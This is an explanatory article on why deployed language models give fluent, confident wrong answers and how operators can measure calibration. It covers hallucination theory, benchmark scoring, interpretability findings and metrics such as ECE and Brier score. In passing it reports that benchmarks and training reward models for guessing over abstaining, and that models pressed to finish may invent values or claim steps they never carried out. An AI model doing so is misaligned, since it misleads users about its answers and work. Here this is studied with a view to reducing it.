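# Confident errors in deployed language models: calibration and reliability under limits of time, cost and capacity

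## Confident errors, calibration and operational pressure explained

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use language models to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. Some of what the models write is false, and the false parts often read just like the true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes what happened when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, who was one of the researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong.

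Each of those titles is a confident error, meaning a false statement written fluently and with no sign of doubt. When the model has made up the content, the error is commonly called a "hallucination". Confident errors also include mistakes that involve no invention, such as a wrong sum or a misread contract clause, if the surrounding text sounds certain.

### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, based on all the text so far, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

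$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the model. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and a lower $T$ gives the most likely tokens a larger share of the probability.

The result is a list of probabilities, and a step called sampling picks one token from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each with a length equal to its token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next list, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

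Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1 (treating each city as one token). At $T = 1$, the system writes "Sydney" three times in ten. At $T = 0.5$, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, so errors become less frequent. But if the model had given Sydney 0.6 and Canberra 0.3, the same change would have made errors more frequent. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

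The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers mainly do this by training the model further on selected examples, rewarding the kinds of output people prefer, and, for tasks such as mathematics and code, rewarding answers that a program can check.

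A deployed model works inside a larger product. The company running it usually starts each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Many current models also write reasoning tokens before the answer, breaking the problem into steps and trying out alternatives. These tokens improve results on hard problems but add time and expense, because the model produces them one at a time like any other token. Models can also use tools to get outside information. The model writes a request, such as a web search, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues from.

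### Fluency and truth are separate properties

Pretraining doesn't mark sentences as true or false. The model is trained to predict the next token, and a fluent falsehood can be a very likely continuation. As Aboulalaâ explains, a model can be right about how often a token follows a given phrase and still give high probability to a false statement, because "this token comes next" and "this claim is true" are different events. In the Australian example, both "Canberra" and "Sydney" finish the sentence grammatically, and the wording of the finished sentence doesn't show how probable the sampled word was.

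Researchers who evaluate text already score the two properties apart. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as a judge of fluency and instructs it not to penalise false or unsupported claims. The separation also runs the other way, with clumsy text that gets its content right. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), large models put supplied facts into sentences in Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. They kept an average score of 4.85 for faithfulness to those facts while their fluency score fell to 3.53. (Faithfulness to supplied facts is not quite truth, since the supplied facts may themselves be wrong.)

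Fluency is some evidence of a person's competence, at least in their own field. Readers seem to judge language models the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of over-reliance, with users trusting incorrect outputs because they are fluent and confident.

### Being accurate, being calibrated and sounding sure

Take a system that answers 100 questions and attaches a confidence of 90% to every answer. Of the 100 answers, 70 are right.

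The system's calibration, the match between confidence and correctness, is poor. It gave 90% confidence each time but got only 70 of 100 answers right, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 errors instead of 30. Bad luck does not explain the gap, because a calibrated system with the same confidence would get about 90 answers right, give or take about three if the questions are independent.

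Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, give the general definition. Let $S$ be the confidence score, meaning any number attached to an answer as an estimate of the chance that it is correct, and let $C$ equal 1 when the answer is right. Perfect calibration requires

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t$$

for every value $t$ between 0 and 1. Answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, answers with a score of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, and so on. A calibrated model can therefore still be wrong, and often. It is wrong at the rate its scores predict.

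Sounding sure is a property of the wording. It can go with any accuracy and any calibration, as three imaginary systems show:

| System | Right answers out of 100 | Confidence score on each answer | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90% | Assured |
| B | 70 | 70% | Assured |
| C | 95 | 70% | Full of hedges |

System A is the example above. System B makes as many errors as A but is calibrated. If its scores go into a log that users never open, users still see the same 30 confident errors. System C is the most accurate of the three but expresses the least confidence. It is also poorly calibrated, because it is underconfident, and someone who judged the systems by tone would choose a less accurate one.

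The source of the confidence score also matters. It can come from the model's token probabilities or from verbalised confidence, which the model writes in words or figures when asked. Verbalised confidence is convenient, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that it is more generated text, and that training has shown the model how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. A written "90%" may not match the token probabilities.

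The simplest way to act on a confidence score is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The answering threshold is the score above which the system gives its answer, and coverage is the share of questions it answers rather than declines or hands over. System B cannot use a threshold because its scores, though calibrated, are all 70% and don't indicate which 30 answers are wrong.

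Now suppose a better method gives 60 of the same 100 answers a score of 95%, and 57 of those are right. The other 40 get a score of about 33%, and 13 of those are right. With a threshold of 80%, the system answers 60 questions and makes 3 errors instead of 30. Its coverage is then 60%, and it withholds 13 correct answers.

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported nearly equal accuracy for two of its 2025 models, with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

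A low confidence score does not by itself make a model abstain. Hu and colleagues note that a model may express low confidence and still answer, because its training favours responding. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting models to abstain when they should, also cites evidence that current models may fail to use their stated confidence to choose sensibly between answering and declining. An operator may therefore prefer to apply the confidence threshold in separate software.

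### Operational pressure

All the figures above belong to one configuration, meaning an exact combination of model, effort setting, system prompt, numerical precision and tools. Configurations change easily. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from low to max, that controls how many tokens a model uses. Claude Opus 5 runs at high by default, while its successor, Opus 5.5, runs at medium, so a customer who relies on the default and changes only the model name also lowers the effort. Even the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5.

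Operational pressure means the limits on time, length, cost or computing capacity that a deployed model works under, and the demands on it to finish. It takes five forms.

The most familiar form of operational pressure is a limit on thinking time. Operators cut the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use for thinking before it answers, to get faster replies or smaller bills. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) presented the model's effort control in the context of business customers' growing concern about AI costs. With less thinking, the model may skip a search or check that would have caught a mistake, then give the unchecked answer in the same tone as a checked one. Anthropic warns that its small model Haiku 5.5 may skip searches and checks when it runs long agent tasks at low effort. Anthropic also tells users in a tutorial that too much effort can lead a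 model to keep checking a correct answer until it abandons it.

Controlling the length of answers is different from controlling effort, which hardly changes reply length on some models. A length limit cuts off the output at a fixed number of tokens, and an instruction to be brief changes the style. Short answers can hide errors by leaving out the caveat or working that would have let a reader notice them. But longer answers are not necessarily better. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, weaker models tended to write longer and less precise answers.

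Demands to finish are another source of pressure. A user may insist on a complete result by a deadline, or an automated process may accept only a completed form. If the request leaves no way to report a gap, the model may invent a value or claim to have done a step it never carried out.

Cheaper or faulty serving can cause errors through the hardware and software that run a model for its users. An operator may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, or a bug may affect routing, caching or sampling. Any of these can shift the token probabilities or change how the system draws from them, producing more wrong answers while the prose stays fluent enough that nobody suspects a fault. One badly chosen token may be enough to cause a wrong answer, since the model bases later tokens on it.

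The last form of pressure is receiving more requests than the system can handle. The operator can let requests queue, turn some away, or use a fallback, which sends a request to another model or a cheaper setting when the first choice is unavailable or too slow. A fallback can raise the error rate and hide the increase, because a weaker model answers in the same confident tone and the user cannot tell that the configuration has changed. Overload also creates the other pressures, since an obvious way to free capacity is to cut thinking time and answer length.

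Pressure can change accuracy, confidence or both, and an operator who tracks only one will miss changes in the other. Suppose less thinking lowers a system's accuracy from 70% to 60% and its stated confidence from 90% to 80%. The gap between them is still 20 points, so a dashboard that tracked only the gap would show no change, even though the system now gives ten more wrong answers in every hundred.

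### The order of work

For someone who runs or evaluates a deployed language model, the first step is to understand what causes confident errors, because the causes suggest what to test. The next step is to measure calibration. The developer's documents may not help much with this, because Hu and colleagues found no calibration metrics in any of the reports they surveyed on major models released after GPT-4. Once calibration has been measured, the operator can choose a confidence score and correct it. A developer who controls the training can also teach the model to state its uncertainty.

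The next tests put the model under pressure by limiting its thinking, shortening its answers and demanding that it finish, and they also check whether the serving system is causing errors. The answering threshold can be set only after these tests, because a threshold that holds errors to 5% at high effort may let through far more at low effort. Planning for heavy traffic comes last, because every fallback is another configuration and may need its own threshold.

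## Why wrong answers come out fluent and confident

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The example comes from a paper by Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods, and that post-training then fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

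### Judging an answer is easier than writing one

Each plausible reply to a set of questions is either a valid reply, in the set $\mathcal{V}$, or an error, in the set $\mathcal{E}$. A model that writes good replies must in effect tell the two apart, because it has to favour valid replies over every alternative. The proof turns this into a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid replies, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item as valid or an error, and guessing at random gets half of them wrong on average.

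Any language model can take this test without writing a word. Compute the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that the model gives to a reply $x$, and label the reply valid if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test items that this method labels wrongly, and let $\text{err}$ be the chance that a reply sampled from the model is an error. Then

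$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between how often replies above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text.

A numerical example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the method wrongly accepts 10% of the errors and wrongly rejects 30% of the valid text, so that it mislabels 20% of the test. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the model writes one of these errors at least 10% of the time. Real text falls below the threshold 30% of the time, so the model's own output does too, give or take $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid replies fall below the threshold, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they make up at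 most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's total output. The rest of the low-probability output is errors. The total error rate is therefore at least 40%, twice the share of mislabelled items, minus the corrections $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ and $\delta$.

If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is then just below the threshold of 1/364, so the method rejects every date and mislabels half the test. The bound gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which matches the 364 in 365 chance that a random date is wrong.

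Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the model put too much or too little total probability on the replies above the threshold, multiplying those probabilities by one constant would improve its predictions of the training text. A model flexible enough to make this simple correction will normally have made it by the end of training. The argument doesn't depend on a particular architecture or on writing one token at a time, so it doesn't rely on the popular explanation that a model's earlier words commit it to a mistake, although that may add errors too.

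The birthday case also shows why the wrong answer sounds confident. The model gave each date a probability of about 0.3%, which is an accurate estimate of that date's chance of being right. But sampling has to pick a date, and the model puts it in a sentence that imitates obituaries and encyclopaedia entries, where birthdays normally appear and are rarely hedged.

### The share of facts that appear only once

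Models can learn the patterns in spelling and seldom misspell words, but birthdays have little or no pattern to learn. For arbitrary facts like these, the theory links the error rate to something a developer could count.

Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eight famous people account for ten mentions each, and 20 other people get one mention each. The singleton rate, meaning the share of mentions that are the only one for their person, is 20%. A statistical estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new, which here is roughly 20%. The model has no information about that person, so the date it gives is nearly always wrong. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's main illustration, which is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model (one that has had no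 post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20 people with a single mention are used only to estimate how many others the text leaves out. The errors don't have to be about those 20, since a large model may well have memorised their birthdays.

The exact theorem has correction terms. For $N$ training examples and a singleton rate $s$, with a probability of at least 99%,

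$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. For birthdays $2/m$ is about half a percentage point. The last term depends heavily on the amount of data. With a million examples it is nearly 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to 18%. The floor can't go much above the singleton rate, because the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate stays at or slightly below it, apart from sampling error.

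There are only about 200 capital cities, and large training sets mention nearly every one many times. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore close to zero, and so is the lower bound on the error rate. When the bound is zero, missing data doesn't force the model to make mistakes, though it can still make them for other reasons.

The theory explains citation errors less well. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists, so the singleton rate does not explain why a model would get it wrong, yet invented references are among the best-known confident errors. Several things probably contribute. Most papers are not famous, and a model asked for literature on a narrow subject soon reaches papers that appeared rarely or never in its training data. A reference also has many parts, and one wrong author or year makes it incorrect. Finally, reference lists repeat a paper's details in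 one form, while a user who asks what a certain researcher has written needs them in another.

A model can also fail on material that appeared often in its training data because it is the wrong kind of model for the task. The standard example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it has only the words "out of" to decide between "her mind" and "his mind". Across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

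Letter counting is a more recent case. DeepSeek-V3, asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the single D is hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, spells the word out letter by letter and gets the count right. More reasoning fixes this kind of error, but it can't provide a birthday that was never in the training data.

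OpenAI lists three further causes of wrong answers. Training text contains falsehoods, which base models repeat. Some questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead, differ from anything in the training text. And some problems, like decrypting a well-encrypted message, are too hard for any computer.

### Testing the link between rare facts and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton rate experimentally. They took facts about films, each a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and repeated some much more often than others. By varying how uneven the repetition was, they could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. They then trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and used it to generate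 10,000 new ones.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%, in a nearly straight line. This supports the theory's prediction that errors increase with the singleton rate, but not the simple version in which the error rate is at least the singleton rate. The full theorem allows a lower error rate because it subtracts a miscalibration term, which also grew with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns chose not to check the inequality strictly because they had found that the strength of each relationship varied a good deal between kinds of model and data.

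If miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate, then adding some on purpose should reduce errors. The two researchers tried this by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of the examples. In the best case, false statements fell by 40% and accuracy did not change. Six of the eight configurations they tested showed a significant reduction. The result is inconvenient for developers, who routinely delete duplicates from their training data and so turn repeated facts into facts that appear only once.

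This evidence is limited because the film models are very simple by present standards, and the tests on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, used fine-tuning on biographies rather than full pretraining. The test also isn't fully independent, since the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

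The theory makes simplifying assumptions, and most of them make its error rates too low. It assumes that the training text is free of errors and that each fact can be written in only one way, and dropping either assumption should add mistakes. Other assumptions could shift the rates in either direction. The theorem on arbitrary facts treats every possible answer as equally likely beforehand, whereas real facts often come with hints, such as a name that suggests a nationality. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. A service whose users ask mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests, and a genealogy service would probably see more.

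### "Calibrated" has a narrower meaning in the theory

Calibration in the theory is a much weaker condition than the match between confidence and correctness that an operator measures. The theory's $\delta$ is the difference, at a single threshold, between how often the model's output lands above it and how often real text does. A model that gives every possible string the same probability has $\delta = 0$ but is useless. So the theory's claim that calibrated base models must make errors doesn't imply that an operator has to choose between good confidence scores and few errors, since a system can have both by abstaining.

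A small $\delta$ also doesn't guarantee that a base model's token probabilities will make good confidence scores. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The probability that each model gave to its final answer differed from its accuracy by 68 to 75 percentage points on average. One likely reason is that the models wrote out their working before they answered. Once the working has ended in "x = 7", the token 7 is almost certain to follow "Answer:", whether or not the algebra is right.

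### Guessing scores better than abstaining

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the answer. According to OpenAI, the problem is that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even when the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

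Two models might know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If the first declines those 40, it scores 60. If the second guesses, it scores 70 on average, with 30 confident errors, and ranks higher on a leaderboard that scores only accuracy. The SimpleQA results for OpenAI's two 2025 models followed this pattern, where o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model but made far more errors.

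The same scoring favours precise answers. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and useful reply to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader checking for an exact date gives it no credit, while "September 30" might be marked correct. Students bluff in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside exams that bluffing has bad consequences.

To see how common this scoring was, the researchers checked ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up information. The researchers think adding another hallucination test does little good if all the prominent tests reward guessing. They would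 rather have existing tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, which would also set how confident a model should be before it answers.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how far it explains a particular product's behaviour. Companies rarely publish their training rewards, and a developer can penalise wrong answers in training however public leaderboards score them. The argument also applies to training itself. Much of current post-training rewards a model when a program confirms its answer, and if a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, this encourages guessing even without a benchmark. Web search reduces the number of questions a model can answer only by guessing, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

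### What post-training does to calibration

The classic evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often those answers were right. They matched much less well after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred outputs. One explanation from the theory is that pretraining penalises a model for misstating probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and has no such penalty built in. A summary of a talk by Vempala about the work with OpenAI puts it more strongly, describing post-training as "destroying calibration".

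That is too strong as a general rule. The GPT-4 charts cover one question format and a single model, now more than three years old. They also show token probabilities, while most users see only the confidence a model states in words. Developers can also train a model for calibration directly, by rewarding it for stating its uncertainty accurately.

Newer measurements of verbalised confidence mostly show the same pattern, though they come from small models. Miao and Ungar compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of about 88%, while the base versions averaged between 60% and 67% for Qwen and between 45% and 52% for Llama, depending on the question set. The tuned version of Mistral-7B averaged 63%, within the range of its base version. These comparisons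 are rough, since base Llama averaged 49% on one of the question sets but 19% on the same set in another experiment in the paper, with no intervention in either case.

A rise in stated confidence wouldn't matter if accuracy rose equally, and the comparison of averages doesn't show whether it did. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, cite earlier studies in which post-trained models were more overconfident than their pretrained counterparts. Their own experiments used only tuned models, and they say the natural next step is to compare successive training stages. There is even less public evidence for the large commercial models of 2026, because developers have largely stopped reporting calibration figures.

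### A refusal that a familiar name can switch off

The theory considers only the probabilities that a model assigns. Researchers have also studied activations, the numbers that a model computes on the way from input to output. Some patterns of activation are associated with recognisable concepts, and researchers can strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from late 2024, declines questions it can't answer, which Anthropic had trained it to do. The researchers found a circuit that is on by default and pushes the model towards saying that it has too little information. When a question mentions something the model has learned about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" pattern becomes active and suppresses this circuit, so the model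 answers. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented-sounding name, the model declined because nothing suppressed the circuit.

The researchers checked this by artificially activating the "known answer" pattern during the question about Batkin. The model then stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can happen without any intervention. If a person's name is familiar but the model has learned little else about them, the "known entity" pattern may still switch off the refusal, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. This helps to explain the puzzle about citations. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper in his field that other people wrote. For a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name a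 paper with confidence. So the risk of a confident error may be highest for moderately well-known subjects, whose names are common in the training text but whose details are not.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The work also covers only one model, and later models may decline questions differently.

### Where the high confidence ratings come from

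The refusal circuit affects whether a model answers. Zhao and colleagues instead studied the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. They used two small instruction-tuned models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second step, rated its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.

For every wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and replaced only that answer with the right one. They then measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers such as 80 and 90 over low ones such as 10 and 20 just before it wrote its confidence rating. To find the cause of overconfidence, they concentrated on cases in which the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

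The researchers traced which internal connections carried the difference and found a small circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers of the network. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings on the two question sets where they ran this check. The components were largely the same across question sets. They responded to whether the model had committed to an answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer was right.

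Miao and Ungar asked whether the models hold any better information. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then found a direction in the activations that predicts this accuracy. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after the researchers grouped similar questions together, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second direction predicted the confidence that the model would state.

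The two directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving along one direction therefore changes almost nothing along the other, so the model can state higher confidence with almost no change in the signal that tracks its accuracy.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the finding means that accuracy and stated confidence have no special link there. A further check supported this, as groups of ten directions for accuracy and for stated confidence were about as far apart as random groups of the same size.

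However, the separation depends on the method. When the researchers computed the directions differently, by subtracting average activations for low cases from those for high cases, the cosine reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for a rating. With a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so the activations linked to high confidence pointed away from those linked to high accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be too strong. The prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem was enough to produce the effect.

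### Repairs from the inside

Both groups tried to correct the stated confidence by changing activations while the model runs, a technique called steering. Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation pattern that goes with inflated confidence and subtracted some of it from ten components, using the same correction for every question. Miao and Ungar set the correction separately for each question. They read the accuracy signal before the model answered, worked out what confidence the model should state, and moved the stated confidence up or down to match.

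The table gives before and after values for expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. PopQA is a set of short factual questions. For Zhao and colleagues, the table shows the best of several steering strengths.

| Study | Model | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | PopQA | 49.2 | 11.1 |
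| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | PopQA | 57.0 | 2.0 |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama-3.1-8B, base | MATH | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Miao and Ungar | Mistral-7B, base | MATH | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Miao and Ungar | Qwen2.5-7B, base | MATH | 36.0 | 10.7 |

These large improvements shrink on other material. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Zhao and colleagues' method cut the error by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. A cruder fix, which overwrote the ten components with a fixed average, cut Llama's error by 97% on PopQA but only 3% on MMLU.

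A method can also narrow the gap while making confidence ratings less useful. For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength that reduced the gap to 2.0 points gave a worse Brier score than a milder setting with a gap of 6.3 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it also penalises a method that gives right and wrong answers similar ratings. Strong steering seems to have corrected the average confidence but reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, which an operator needs to set a threshold for answering.

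Steering in these experiments changed only the rating, not the wrong answers, so it helps only if a person or program acts on the improved rating. It also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. Miao and Ungar's method takes a lot of computation as tested, because it generates 50 ratings per question. Every model in the two studies has 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unknown whether the accuracy signal and the stated confidence are equally separate in the largest current models.

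### Whether confident errors are inevitable

OpenAI argues that language models don't have to hallucinate, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Some commentators have concluded the opposite from mathematical results of this kind. The paper's proof is a deliberately trivial system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never makes anything up. The theorem still holds, since this system doesn't reproduce the statistics of ordinary text and its $\delta$ is large. The bound applies to base models that imitate their training text faithfully, and post-training can move a model away from that imitation.

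The reply is correct, but it proves less than an operator would like. Perfect accuracy is impossible because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so a system without confident errors must sometimes decline to answer, and it is hard to determine how often. The paper cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database with a calculator is an extreme case of the second outcome, since it makes no errors but can answer very few questions.

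A useful system therefore needs to abstain on the right questions, which requires a signal that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. Both the refusal circuit and the accuracy direction suggest that models contain such a signal, but it is far from perfect. A familiar name can set off the signal in the refusal circuit by mistake, and the accuracy direction explained at most 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions.

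## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

An operator can measure calibration using a set of questions and a grade and confidence score for each answer, without access to the model's internal workings. The choice of questions matters most, because the result holds only for similar questions.

### Collecting answers to grade

The best test questions come from the system's own traffic. A random sample of recent requests has the same mix of easy, hard and badly worded questions that users send. The operator can add extra examples of rare questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as those about drug doses, as long as these extra examples count for less in the averages.

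Real traffic may contain too few unanswerable questions to show how the system handles them, so the operator should add some to the test set. A test that uses only questions about invented things is too easy. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on made-up artworks and research papers, then used the same question templates for real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the made-up items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. This fits the idea that a half-familiar name can keep a model from refusing. A good test set therefore also includes questions about obscure real subjects, questions with a false premise, and questions whose answer is missing from the documents the system can search.

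Graders mark each reply as correct, wrong or abstained. Combining "wrong" and "abstained" would reward guessing, as accuracy-only scoring does. When a question has no answer, abstaining is correct and any definite answer is wrong. Graders need a rule for partly correct replies before they start, and they shouldn't see the confidence scores, which could sway them.

The operator also records a confidence score for every answer. Some methods of producing these scores are much better than others, but the measures below work with any of them.

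Evaluators should run the whole question set more than once, because sampling can produce different answers to the same question. Several runs on one day show how much of the variation comes from sampling, and runs on later days can reveal changes in the product or in the web pages it searches. Repeats don't replace a larger set, though, because asking 200 questions three times still tests the model on only 200 questions.

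### Four measures and the decisions they serve

Suppose a system gives 200 answers, not counting the questions it declined:

| Confidence score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

In total, 135 of the 200 answers are right, or 67.5%.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by confidence score, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

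$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are right. With one bin per row of the table, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.10$.

ECE is the measure to check before taking scores at face value, such as by showing them to users or using them in a cost calculation. If a wrong answer costs \$100 and answers with a 95% score are wrong 20% of the time, the expected loss is \$20 per answer, not the \$5 the score implies. A \$10 human check is therefore worth paying for, though it would look like a waste of money based on the score alone.

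A system that gave all 200 answers a score of 67.5% would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for sorting answers.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025. The 200 answers add up to 41.25, so the Brier score is about 0.206. Lower is better, and the system that always says 67.5% scores 0.219. The Brier score therefore favours the original system, even though its calibration is worse. Splitting the score into three parts shows why:

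$$0.206 \approx 0.219 + 0.014 - 0.027$$

The 0.219 depends only on overall accuracy. The 0.014 is the penalty for miscalibration, and the 0.027 is a credit for separating answers into groups with different accuracy. If the operator replaced the scores of 95%, 70% and 50% with 80%, 70% and 40%, the penalty would disappear and the Brier score would fall to about 0.193.

This makes the Brier score a good way to choose between two confidence scores for the same answers. It works less well for comparing models, because a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its confidence matches correctness no better.

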